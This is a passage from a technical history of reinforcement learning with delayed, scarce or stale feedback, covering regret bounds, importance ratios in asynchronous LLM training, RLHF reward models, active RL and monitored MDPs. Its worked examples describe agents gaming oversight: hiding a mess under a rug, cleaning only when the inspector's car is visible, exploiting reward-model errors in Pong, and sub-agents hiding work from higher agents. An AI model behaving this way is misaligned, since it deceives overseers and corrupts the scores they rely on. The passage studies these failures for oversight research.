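Here $R_T^{\text{base}}$ is the regret of an ordinary learner without delay, $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is than the best one, and $G_i^*$ is the largest number of reports on option $i$ that are outstanding at once. If one advertisement gets clicks from 5% of visitors and another from 4%, and reports arrive at most 100 rounds late, the delay adds at most $0.01 \times 100$, or one click, to the regret, however long the website runs.

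To get this bound, Joulani and colleagues kept a queue of reports for each option. An ordinary learner chooses an option and takes the next report from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the system keeps choosing the same option until a report arrives. This works because reports on the same option are interchangeable. It also requires that the delay be independent of the outcome. If a website logged every missed click immediately and every click a week later, the early reports would make all advertisements look useless.

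In an adversarial problem, the rewards may change from round to round in any way at all. A late report may then describe conditions that no longer hold. With a constant delay of $\tau$ rounds, one remedy is to run $\tau + 1$ separate copies of the learner in rotation. With a delay of 100, copy 1 handles rounds 1, 102, 203 and so on, and it always has the report on its last decision before it must decide again. No copy experiences any delay, but each learns from only $T/(\tau+1)$ rounds. If a single copy has regret $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ rounds, the total is

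$$(\tau+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{\tau+1}} = \sqrt{(1+\tau)\,T}$$

For $T = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 100$, there are 101 copies. Each makes about 99 decisions and has a regret of about 10, so the total regret is about 1,005, compared with 100 without delay.

No method can do much better under full information, where the learner eventually finds out what every option would have earned. An adversary can keep the rewards constant within blocks of 101 rounds and change them between blocks. The learner gets no feedback on a block until it is over, so each mistake lasts 101 rounds. This lower bound goes back to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002). Joulani and colleagues extended the method of several copies to varying delays and more limited feedback.

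In the adversarial case, Joulani and colleagues describe delay as multiplying the regret, and a delay of 100 rounds multiplies it by about 10, the square root of 101. They did not know whether their bound was the best possible under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 2016 that it was not, and that the optimum for $A$ options is of order $\sqrt{(A+\tau)T}$, as Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020) recount in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*. With ten options and the same delay, that is about 1,049, whereas the several copies would give about 3,178. So delay contributes an added term here too. The difference from the stochastic case, according to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), is that this term keeps growing with the number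 of rounds.

### Whole episodes with late feedback

A reinforcement learning agent makes many decisions per episode and also has to learn where its actions lead. In the theoretical work on this case, the agent plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The feedback on episode $k$ arrives $d_k$ episodes late, and $D$ is the sum of these delays. Regret is now the gap between the agent's expected returns and those of the best fixed policy.

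Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied stochastic delays, drawn independently from one distribution with a finite mean $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ that the learner does not need to know. The learner knows the reward function from the start but has to learn how the environment responds, and each whole trajectory arrives late. Their "lazy updating" method works with a broad class of optimistic algorithms. It keeps the policy fixed until the observation count for some combination of state, action and step has grown by a factor of $1 + 1/\alpha$, which means doubling when $\alpha = 1$.

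Lancewicki and colleagues let an adversary choose the costs (rewards with the sign reversed) and the delays in advance, with no limit on how long the delays could be or how they related to the costs. They criticized the method of several copies because it needs as many copies as the longest delay. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 episodes have immediate feedback and the other has a delay of 9,999. The bound for several copies is then of order $\sqrt{K(d_{\max}+1)} = 10{,}000$, which is as bad as learning nothing. A bound of order $\sqrt{K+D}$ gives about 141.

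They reached $\sqrt{K+D}$ under full information, but only $(K+D)^{2/3}$ under bandit feedback, where the agent sees just the costs along its own path. Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*, closed most of that gap. They assumed that the learner knows $K$ and $D$ and that no delay exceeds $\sqrt{D}$, though they note that standard techniques can remove both assumptions. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, then found the first bound with the best possible dependence on $S$, $A$, $K$ and $D$ together. These are the main results, without constants, logarithmic factors or lower-order terms:

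| Source | Setting | What arrives late | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howson and colleagues | Stochastic | Whole trajectory | $(1+\frac{1}{\alpha})R_{\text{base}} + \frac{H^2SA\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]}{\log(1+1/\alpha)}$ |
| Lancewicki and colleagues | Adversarial, full information | Costs | $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK} + H^2\sqrt{D}$ |
| Lancewicki and colleagues | Adversarial, bandit | Costs | $HS\sqrt{A}K^{2/3} + H^2D^{2/3} + H^2d_{\max}$ |
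| Jin and colleagues | Adversarial, bandit | Costs | $H^2S\sqrt{AK} + (HSA)^{1/4}H\sqrt{D}$ |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Adversarial, bandit | Costs | $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK} + H^3\sqrt{D}$ |

The last row uses a different definition of $S$, which counts a state separately for each step of the episode at which it can occur.

As with advertisements, the delay term in the stochastic bound does not depend on the number of episodes, but it can still be very large. Howson and colleagues ran experiments on a chain of 30 states, with 30 steps per episode, two actions and an average delay of 100 episodes. At $\alpha = 1$, the delay term is about 7.8 million, before constants. An episode can lose at most 30, so the bound guarantees nothing until about 260,000 episodes have passed. In the experiments, the extra regret rose linearly with the average delay, which supports the form of the bound more than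 its size. Updating as soon as any feedback arrived worked best in practice, although its theoretical guarantee is weaker for several algorithms.

Human overseers can often see at once what an agent did and need time only to judge it. Howson and colleagues expect a smaller delay term in that case, $HSA\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, and proved this bound for one algorithm. But they assume that delays are independent of everything else, which is doubtful for human judgement because the work that is hardest to grade probably takes longest. Jin and colleagues objected to independent delays on similar grounds, since costs and delays are often correlated in practice.

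Kulkarni and colleagues also used delay on purpose. Their algorithm evaluates the policy of episode $k$ using later episodes, and keeps updating the policy while it waits for them. Later policies behave differently, so the algorithm randomly discards some of their trajectories to make the rest follow the old policy's distribution. The waiting adds no more regret than ordinary estimation error does. Discarding trajectories this way requires comparing how likely two policies are to take the same actions, which is also the main problem in training language models on old data.

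### Language models and stale data

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and a complete answer is an episode. Some answers take far longer to generate than others, and expensive processors sit idle if training waits for the slowest. Asynchronous systems therefore generate answers and update the model at the same time. By the time an answer is scored and used in an update, the model has changed, often several times. Researchers call such data stale and measure staleness in policy versions. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), staleness builds up both while the model generates an answer and while the finished answer waits for the trainer. In some systems, different parts of one answer come from different versions of the model.

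The standard correction is the importance ratio. If $\mu$ is the old policy that produced the answer and $\pi_\theta$ is the current one, the ratio for token $y_t$ in context $s_t$ is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|s_t)}{\mu(y_t|s_t)}$$

Suppose the old policy chose a token 10% of the time and the current one would choose it 30% of the time. The old data contain that token only a third as often as new data would, so it should count three times. For a single choice, this weighting gives the correct average:

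$$\sum_y \mu(y|s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y|s)}{\mu(y|s)}\,A(s,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|s)\,A(s,y)$$

The exact weight for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, which is very unstable. A 1,000-token answer has a weight of about 21,000 if every token has become 1% more likely in relative terms, and about 0.00004 if every token has become 1% less likely. A few answers would therefore dominate each update. Many systems instead weight each token by its own ratio, which is far less noisy but ignores how the change of policy affects the likelihood of reaching that point in the answer.

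Most systems also limit the ratios. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and the clip function keeps the ratio within $\epsilon$ of 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good token whose ratio is 3 has already passed the upper limit of 1.2. Raising its probability further gains nothing, so it has no effect on the update. PPO uses this rule to keep each update small, but with stale data, a token may have passed the limit before the update begins.

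*AsyncWebRL* (2026), on training agents that use websites, describes how this slows learning, and adopts an earlier remedy that splits the ratio in two:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu} = \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the policy at the start of the current update. If the token's probability was 10% when the old policy produced it, 30% at the start of the update and 33% now, the factors are 3 and 1.1. The 3 corrects for staleness, and the method applies PPO's limit only to the 1.1, so the token still contributes to the update.

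Another option is to cap the ratio only from above. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports that caps between 2 and 10 generally worked well in large-scale training and removed much of its instability. A higher cap reduces bias but increases variance, the same trade-off as in choosing $\lambda$ for temporal-difference learning.

The theory of delay had arrived at a similar correction. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov (2023), in *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP*, multiply each late estimate by

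$$\frac{\pi^k(a|s)}{\max\{\pi^k(a|s),\,\pi^{k+d_k}(a|s)\}},$$

where $\pi^k$ is the policy that acted and $\pi^{k+d_k}$ the policy in use when the score arrives. If the action has gone from 20% to 80% in the meantime, the factor is a quarter. If it has become rarer, the factor is 1. The purpose is to limit the variance, since a noisy estimate does more damage when the agent now takes the action often. Their bound for unknown environments, $H^3S\sqrt{AK} + H^3\sqrt{D}$, was the first near-optimal one for this kind of gradual policy update.

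Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* that stale data can make training collapse. They argue that using one limit for all tokens is a mistake, because ratios naturally vary more where the model is uncertain what to write next. When they scaled the limits to that uncertainty, training remained stable on data up to 30 policy versions old. Their method matched the results of synchronous training with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, and ran 2.6 times as fast. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult search questions, their method scored 6.9% higher than the best competing asynchronous method. *Stale but Stable* (2026) also found that a fixed limit becomes brittle as staleness grows, and tightened one side of it for staler tokens. In both papers the developers tested their own method, so the size of the gains is less certain than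 the problem itself.

Researchers are still studying why training collapses. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the collapse to a bias in the updates that compounds from one synchronization of the model to the next. The overview also notes that staleness accounts for only part of the ratio, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities even for the same version of the model. The advantage estimates can also go out of date, because they depend on what the old policy wrote next. *COPC* (2026) corrects them together with the ratio.

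*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested its method both with fixed delays and in a simulated system where longer answers were staler. The second test is more realistic and breaks the assumption of independent delays. If hard questions need long answers, the model's data on hard questions will be the oldest. The method limits the average ratio of a group of answers, so its bias disappears as the groups get larger, unlike the bias from limiting each answer's ratio separately. It outperformed the other asynchronous methods in both tests, on mathematical and other reasoning problems.

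### Scores that are wrong as well as late

The delays in these systems come from slow generation and queues, and are far shorter than the weeks that some consequences of an action take to appear. The regret bounds cover delays of any length, but they rest on two assumptions that matter more as the delay grows. They assume that every episode starts from the same state, so damage does not carry over from one to the next, and that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, so no single mistake can be a disaster. Neither assumption holds for an agent that deletes a company's records while its overseer is still reading last week's logs, because the damage is severe and lasts into later episodes.

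The bounds also assume that a late score is correct when it arrives. Even the adversarial setting doesn't cover misleading scores, because the adversary chooses the true losses and regret is computed from those same losses. Importance ratios don't fix a wrong score either, because they correct only for the change in policy.

Suppose cleaning properly is worth 0.6 per round and hiding the mess under a rug is worth 0.5, but a quick glance scores the hiding at 0.7. A learner that trains on the glance will settle on hiding and lose 0.1 per round. After 10,000 rounds, it has lost about 1,000, roughly the most that the adversarial bound allows a learner to lose when correct scores arrive 100 rounds late. After a million rounds, it has lost about 100,000, while a learner with the late but correct scores has lost at most about 10,050, again ignoring constants. If the inspector who arrives 100 rounds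 later is also fooled by the rug, the learner loses reward because of the delay and still learns to hide the mess.

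## 2016 onward: learning when an overseer scores only some episodes

Even an inspector who could not be fooled would leave most work unscored, because a careful inspection takes hours. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which models this situation. The agent sees only a few of its rewards, but all of them count towards its performance. The proposal draws heavily on an earlier informal essay by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper.

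In the random version of the problem, the overseer scores a random subset of episodes. In the active version, the agent requests the scores it expects to learn most from, while trying to keep both the number of requests and the training time low.

### What it costs to score one episode in ten

The simplest learner discards the unscored episodes and applies an ordinary algorithm to the rest. Amodei and colleagues treat this as the baseline for better methods and expect it to learn very slowly. If the overseer scores 10% of episodes, the learner needs ten times as many episodes to collect the same number of scores.

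Another simple method keeps every episode and scales up the scores that do arrive. If the overseer scores each episode with probability $p$, the learner trains on

$$\hat{R} = \begin{cases} R/p & \text{if the episode has a score} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The estimate $\hat{R}$ has mean $p \times R/p = R$, so it is unbiased. Its variance is $R^2(1-p)/p$. With a true reward of 1 and $p = 0.1$, the learner receives 10 in one episode out of ten, on average, and 0 in the others, which gives a variance of $0.1 \times 10^2 - 1^2 = 9$. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.1 therefore takes 900 episodes, even though the true reward never varies, because the random choice of which episodes to score creates all the noise.

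Counting missing scores as zero, without scaling, does little harm if every episode has the same chance of being scored and there are no other rewards, because it shrinks all average rewards by the same factor. It does harm when the chance depends on what the agent did. Suppose an inspector checks 20% of cleaned kitchens and 5% of cleaned basements, and a clean kitchen is worth 0.5 and a clean basement 0.9. With missing scores counted as zero, kitchens earn 0.1 on average and basements 0.045, so the agent learns to clean kitchens even though clean basements are worth more. Dividing each score by the probability of inspection restores the averages to 0.5 and 0.9. This works only if the learner knows the probabilities and none of them is zero, since a room that is never inspected produces no scores to scale.

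A prediction of the reward can remove most of the noise. If the learner predicts a reward of $b$ for an episode, it can use $b$ when there is no score and add a scaled-up correction when there is one:

$$\hat{R} = \begin{cases} b + (R-b)/p & \text{if the episode has a score} \\ b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The mean is still $R$, however bad the prediction, and the variance is now $(R-b)^2(1-p)/p$. If the learner predicts 0.9 and the true score is 1, the variance drops from 9 to 0.09, so 9 episodes are as informative as 900 were before. Unscored episodes can therefore be very useful to a learner that can predict their scores reasonably well.

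### Four uses for unscored episodes

Amodei and colleagues list four ways to use the episodes the overseer doesn't score. The most direct is to train a model on the scored episodes to predict the reward, either for each step or for the whole episode, and use it to estimate the missing scores. The learner should give less weight to uncertain estimates. Amodei and colleagues thought this approach was very feasible, because many reinforcement learning methods already fit something similar when they learn a value function as a baseline.

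The agent can also choose which scores to request, so that the reward model improves faster. In Space Invaders, an agent might notice that frames where an enemy ship blows up look important, and request the score for one of them. It might learn nearly all of the game's reward structure from a few such requests.

Unscored episodes also show which state follows which action, and the remaining two ideas use only this information. Unsupervised value iteration uses these transitions to improve value estimates. In the row of ten states from the discussion of temporal-difference learning, one scored episode shows that leaving state 10 gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. The learner can then fill in these rewards on nine unscored episodes and carry the value back to state 1 as fast as if all ten episodes had been scored. Unsupervised model learning uses the same transitions to predict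 what each action will do, which helps an agent that plans ahead.

Much of the work would be finding proxies for the true reward and learning when to trust them. A cleaning robot might first learn to rely on the user's answer to "is the room clean?", and then on an easier check, looking for visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing this on Atari games, where an agent could learn from a small number of true rewards and otherwise rely on the score shown on the screen. In a harder variant, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one.

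"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also suggested a very simple first experiment, balancing a pole with the reward visible on only a random 10% of episodes. The paper expected this to probably succeed because the rewards in such tasks are so simple. For the same reason, success would tell us little about judging complicated work.

### Can a rare but reliable score make an agent more honest?

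Amodei and colleagues argued that giving an agent its real score reliably but rarely may encourage it to be transparent. Such an agent benefits from signs of that score that are easier to get, such as the user's reaction on entering the room. They concluded that the agent would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because the user's reaction would then no longer predict the real score.

This is plausible for an agent that plans its own learning. But an ordinary REINFORCE-type learner gets no reward for keeping its future feedback informative. The only pressure against hiding is the low score it gets whenever an inspection detects hiding. That pressure can fail completely if the agent can tell which episodes will be scored.

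Suppose that proper cleaning earns 1 from the inspector and uses battery power worth 0.3, which the agent observes every evening. Hiding the mess earns 0 and uses no power. The inspector comes on one evening in ten, and the learner scales the inspector's scores up tenfold. Now let the inspector's car be visible from the window:

| Policy | Average return in training | True average performance |
|---|---|---|
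| Always clean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Clean only when the car is there | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Never clean | 0 | 0 |

Training favours a policy that cleans only on the one evening in ten when the inspector comes. This policy saves battery on the other nine evenings and would still get a perfect score at every inspection, even though it does only a tenth of the cleaning it should.

A weaker clue does less damage. If the agent thinks that tonight's chance of an inspection is $q$, cleaning adds an expected $10q$ to its reward and subtracts 0.3, so cleaning is the better choice whenever $q$ is above 3%. It would still be the better choice after a clue that lowers the chance from 10% to 5%. The scaling is essential, because without it an agent with no clue about inspections would gain only 0.1 on average from cleaning, lose 0.3, and learn never to clean.

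The obvious remedy is to wait until the agent has finished its episodes and then choose at random which ones to score, so that nothing during an episode can reveal the choice. This works for computer code or a recorded conversation, which stay the same until somebody reads them, but not for an office that is dirty again by morning. A reward model is also insufficient, because it learns from inspected evenings, and if the agent always cleans on those, the training data contains no examples of hiding.

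### Reward models trained on human comparisons

The first of the four ideas became by far the most influential. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents that never saw the true reward. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent learned from that function by ordinary reinforcement learning.

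Knox and Stone's TAMER had already learned a model of a trainer's responses, but its agents took the action with the highest predicted response. Christiano and colleagues instead trained their agents to maximize the sum of predicted rewards over time, so the trainer did not have to foresee the long-term value of each action.

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and improved its policy using the predicted rewards. The system picked pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the resulting behaviour and sent them to the person. The reward model $\hat{r}$ was continually refitted to all the comparisons collected so far. If $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

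$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1)} + e^{\sum \hat{r}(\sigma^2)}},$$

where each sum adds up the predicted rewards over all the steps of a clip. Only the difference between the sums matters. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first is larger by 2, it is about 88%. Chess ratings work in the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Training adjusts $\hat{r}$ to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

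People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, which lowers a predicted probability of 88% to about 84%. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. Choosing clips this way had mixed results, and in some tasks choosing them at random worked better.

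These are the main results, with the amount of human judgement that went into each:

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning on most, with large differences between games |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Consistent backflips with upright landings |
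| A two-legged robot moving forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned the behaviour |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

In the robotics and Atari tasks, contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, taking three to five seconds per comparison and between 30 minutes and 5 hours in total. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so reducing the labour further would not have saved much.

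The backflip is the most convincing result, because nobody had a good reward function for it. The comparisons with the true reward are less certain than they look, since each result with real human feedback comes from a single training run, and one of the paper's authors supplied the feedback for two of the robotics tasks. Human judgement sometimes worked better than the true reward. On Enduro, an agent would rarely pass other cars by chance, but people rewarded any progress towards passing them, which in effect shaped the reward.

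When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had seen only an untrained agent's play, so it had learned only part of the game. As the agent improved, it reached situations the model had never seen and exploited the model's mistakes there. The overseer therefore has to keep scoring new behaviour throughout training.

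The clips were also very short, which suited these tasks. A person can recognize a backflip in two seconds. On the game Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The problem would be worse for a decision whose consequences appear an hour later. The agent adds up predicted rewards over long periods, but those predictions are based only on what people could see in the clips.

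### Paying to see a reward

If a score takes somebody's time, the agent should request one only when it is worth the cost. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a workshop in 2016, studied an agent that must pay a fixed cost $c$ each time it wants to see a reward. It still earns the rewards that it does not see. In a simple problem with several options and no changing state, the regret after $n$ rounds is

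$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\mu^* - r_t + c\,q_t\right)\right],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to look in round $t$ and 0 if it does not.

The fee raises the worst-case growth of regret over $n$ rounds from $n^{1/2}$, the rate in an ordinary problem of this kind, to $n^{2/3}$. After a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

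A rough calculation explains the difference. Telling apart two options whose average rewards differ by a small gap $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. When observations are free, each trial of the worse option loses only $\Delta$, so the total loss from finding the better one is about $1/\Delta$. When each observation has a fixed fee, the total rises to about $1/\Delta^2$. The agent can also give up searching and accept a loss of up to $n\Delta$ over $n$ rounds. The worst gap for the agent is where searching and giving up lose the same amount. With free observations, this gap is $\Delta = n^{-1/2}$ and the regret is $n^{1/2}$. With a fee, the gap is $\Delta = n^{-1/3}$ and the regret is $n^{2/3}$.

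Optimism does not tell the agent when to observe a score, because whatever the agent believes about the options, choosing one and observing its score always appears worse by $c$ than choosing it without observing. Judging each observation by its immediate benefit doesn't work either. A single score rarely changes which option looks best, so it seems worthless, and the agent stops observing too soon.

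Krueger and colleagues propose a heuristic that considers several observations together. It estimates how many observations it would take to make the second-best option look as good as the best, and recommends observing only if their total cost is small compared with the expected loss from committing now. In simulations, the heuristic came close to the best competing method but never beat it, though its performance suffered less when the cost of observing changed.

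They also show that the best strategy is to look for some number of rounds and then never again, because information loses value as fewer rounds remain to use it in. This result holds when the options and their average rewards stay fixed. A learning agent keeps producing behaviour that nobody has seen before, as the Pong agent shows, so it would be a mistake for a human overseer to inspect it closely at first and then leave it alone.

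In problems with many states, some scores are never worth requesting. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the value of that position cannot improve any decision. Krueger and colleagues built a small environment with a long corridor that forks at the end, where only the scores for the last two states are worth requesting. Methods that estimated the value of information separately for each state did better there but worse in a plain chain of states, where they requested scores too often. The experiments were small, and Krueger and colleagues do not present them as a rigorous test. They also assume that a score arrives immediately and concerns only the current action, which leaves out the delays of human judgement.

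### Monitored Markov decision processes

Whether an agent sees its reward can depend on more than a fee. A supervisor may be absent, or a sensor may cover only half the building. In 2024, Parisi and other researchers introduced the monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) to cover such cases. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that moves between states and earns rewards. A Mon-MDP adds a second process, the monitor, which controls what the agent sees of its reward.

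The environment has a state $s^E$ and the monitor has a state $s^M$. At each step, the agent observes both and chooses an action for each, $a^E$ and $a^M$. The environment produces a reward $r^E$, and the monitor a reward $r^M$, which is often a cost. The agent always sees $r^M$, but in place of $r^E$ it sees

$$\hat{r}^E_t = \begin{cases} r^E_t & \text{if the monitor reveals the reward} \\ \bot & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

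The agent's goal is to maximize the discounted sum of $r^E + r^M$, including the rewards it does not see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the task does not change when a supervisor leaves the room, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

The corridor with two coins from the start of this history is a small Mon-MDP. Pushing the button turns the monitor on or off. When it is on, the agent sees what the coins are worth but loses 1 per step, and when it is off, the agent sees $\bot$ instead. Active reinforcement learning is the special case of a Mon-MDP in which the agent can ask to see the reward at any time and always gets an answer.

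The same separation solves the problem of the inspector's car, at least in principle, because the car belongs to the monitor's state and the environment's rewards do not depend on it. A learner that has seen both behaviours inspected, with 1 for cleaning and 0 for hiding, can assign the same rewards on all other evenings. Cleaning is then worth 0.7 after the penalty for battery use, whether or not the car is there. But the designer has to separate the environment from the monitor correctly. If a neural network predicts the reward from a camera image that includes the window, and every scored image has a car in it, the data do not determine the reward for cleaning when the car is absent.

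Filling in missing rewards also creates a vicious circle. The agent needs an accurate reward model to learn which actions are good, but to train the model it has to take actions that look bad, such as pushing a costly button. Optimistic agents avoid those actions, so their models stay wrong. Parisi and colleagues broke the circle by making exploration independent of reward. Their agent keeps count of how often it has tried each action in each state, and takes the least-tried pair as its goal. If $N$ is the count for that pair after $t$ steps, the agent heads for the goal whenever

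$$\frac{\log t}{N} > \bar{\beta},$$

where $\bar{\beta}$ is a fixed threshold. Otherwise, it takes the action that it currently believes to be best. With a threshold of 1, an agent that has taken a million steps explores only if it has tried some pair fewer than 14 times.

The agent learns how to reach a goal through a separate set of Q-learning values, with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It can always observe this reward because it always knows where it is. In the corridor, the agent will eventually push the button because it has seldom done so. Parisi and colleagues proved that the agent tries everything infinitely often while the share of time it spends exploring shrinks to zero. If every reward is visible under some circumstances, the agent converges to the best policy.

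They tested this in small grid worlds with coins worth 0.1 and 1, using five kinds of monitor. The first hid each nonzero reward half the time at random. The second let the agent ask to see a reward for a penalty of 0.2, and the third had a button. The fourth had several experts, with only one available at a time. The fifth required the agent to complete a sequence of penalized actions before it could see any rewards. Over 100 runs per setting, their method was the only one of six to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination of environment and monitor.

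The other methods failed even in the random version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which should be easy, with half the nonzero rewards visible. The agents filled in the missing rewards with a reward model that was wrong at first, and its errors led them away from the states that would have corrected it. Discarding the steps with no visible reward would have avoided that particular error.

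### Rewards that nobody will ever see

To converge to the best policy, an agent must be able to see every reward eventually. Kazemipour and colleagues drop this requirement. If a supervisor never enters the basement, for example, many reward functions fit everything the agent could observe, and exploration cannot tell them apart. The researchers define the best achievable policy as the one that does best under the worst of these reward functions, so the agent treats every reward it can never see as the lowest possible one.

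In their illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, and the agent can never find out which. The cautious policy is to take the gold, even if going left would have led to the treasure.

Pessimism discourages the agent from looking for rewards that are merely hard to see, so their algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, the agent assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen. In "observe" episodes, it tries to see them. If it has tried an action $n$ times and never seen the reward, it gets a bonus equal to an upper estimate of the chance that the next try will reveal it:

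$$1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

With $\beta = 5$, the bonus is 0.99 after one failed attempt, 0.39 after ten and 0.05 after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that seem permanently hidden. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so observe episodes became steadily rarer.

Kazemipour and colleagues also proved the first bound for Mon-MDPs on how long learning takes. With high probability, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value on all but about

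$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the longest episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all. If the monitor reveals rewards 5% of the time and not always, the bound becomes twenty times larger. They show that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable. As a prediction of actual training time, the bound is useless. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the terms in $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ alone multiply it by $10^{13}$.

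In practice, the algorithm learned much faster than that. It did better than the earlier method of Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. With a monitor that had a 5% chance of revealing rewards, it needed 30% fewer steps on average when it was given in advance the details of how the monitor worked. Overseers could often supply this information, since they usually know when they will be available.

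Two details make the results on hidden rewards less impressive. In the main test, the squares with permanently hidden rewards were worth −10, the lowest reward in the environment, so pessimism happened to be right. If those squares had been harmless, the same policy would have avoided them needlessly. The earlier method kept visiting them largely because its reward estimates started at random values, and Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that starting that method with pessimistic estimates would also make it converge eventually.

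All these experiments use small environments in which the agent can keep a separate count for every state. A neural network instead has to generalize from rewards it has seen to ones it hasn't, and may do so wrongly. Mohammedalamen, in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, calls this error overgeneralization. The paper proposes estimating how uncertain each predicted reward is and training a policy that performs acceptably across the plausible values, so that the agent acts cautiously where it cannot see its reward.

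The theory also assumes a truthful monitor, which may hide a reward but never reports a wrong one. It therefore does not cover an inspector who is fooled by dirt swept under a rug.

### Dividing the work among agents

An agent can also learn from fewer scores if each score depends on fewer decisions. Amodei and colleagues suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning for this purpose. A top-level agent makes a small number of broad decisions, such as which room to clean next, and delegates each resulting task to a sub-agent. It rewards the sub-agent for completing the task, and the sub-agent may delegate parts of the task in turn. An evening's cleaning that takes 10,000 movements might become 20 tasks of 500 movements each. The top-level agent then has to divide the user's single score among 20 decisions, while the sub-agents get frequent rewards from the agents above them.

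This moves part of the oversight problem inside the system. A sub-agent that gets its reward when the kitchen looks clean can hide the mess from the top-level agent, just as the top-level agent could hide it from the user. Amodei and colleagues noted the parallel and hoped that each problem might help explain the other.

Tom Yan and Zachary Lipton took up the idea in a 2024 theoretical case study. They assumed that people can give feedback only on pieces of output below a certain size, as when a reviewer can check a page but not a whole book. They showed that a learner can combine numerical scores for small pieces into a good overall policy, with regret per round that shrinks towards zero. If people only say which of two pieces is better, the learner also needs comparisons at the higher level, because knowing the better of two kitchens and the better of two basements does not tell anyone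 whether to clean the kitchen or the basement.

### From scarce feedback to work that people cannot judge

In 2016, "scalable oversight" meant learning from few evaluations by an overseer who could judge the work correctly. Semi-supervised learning, reward models and Monitored MDPs all fit that definition.

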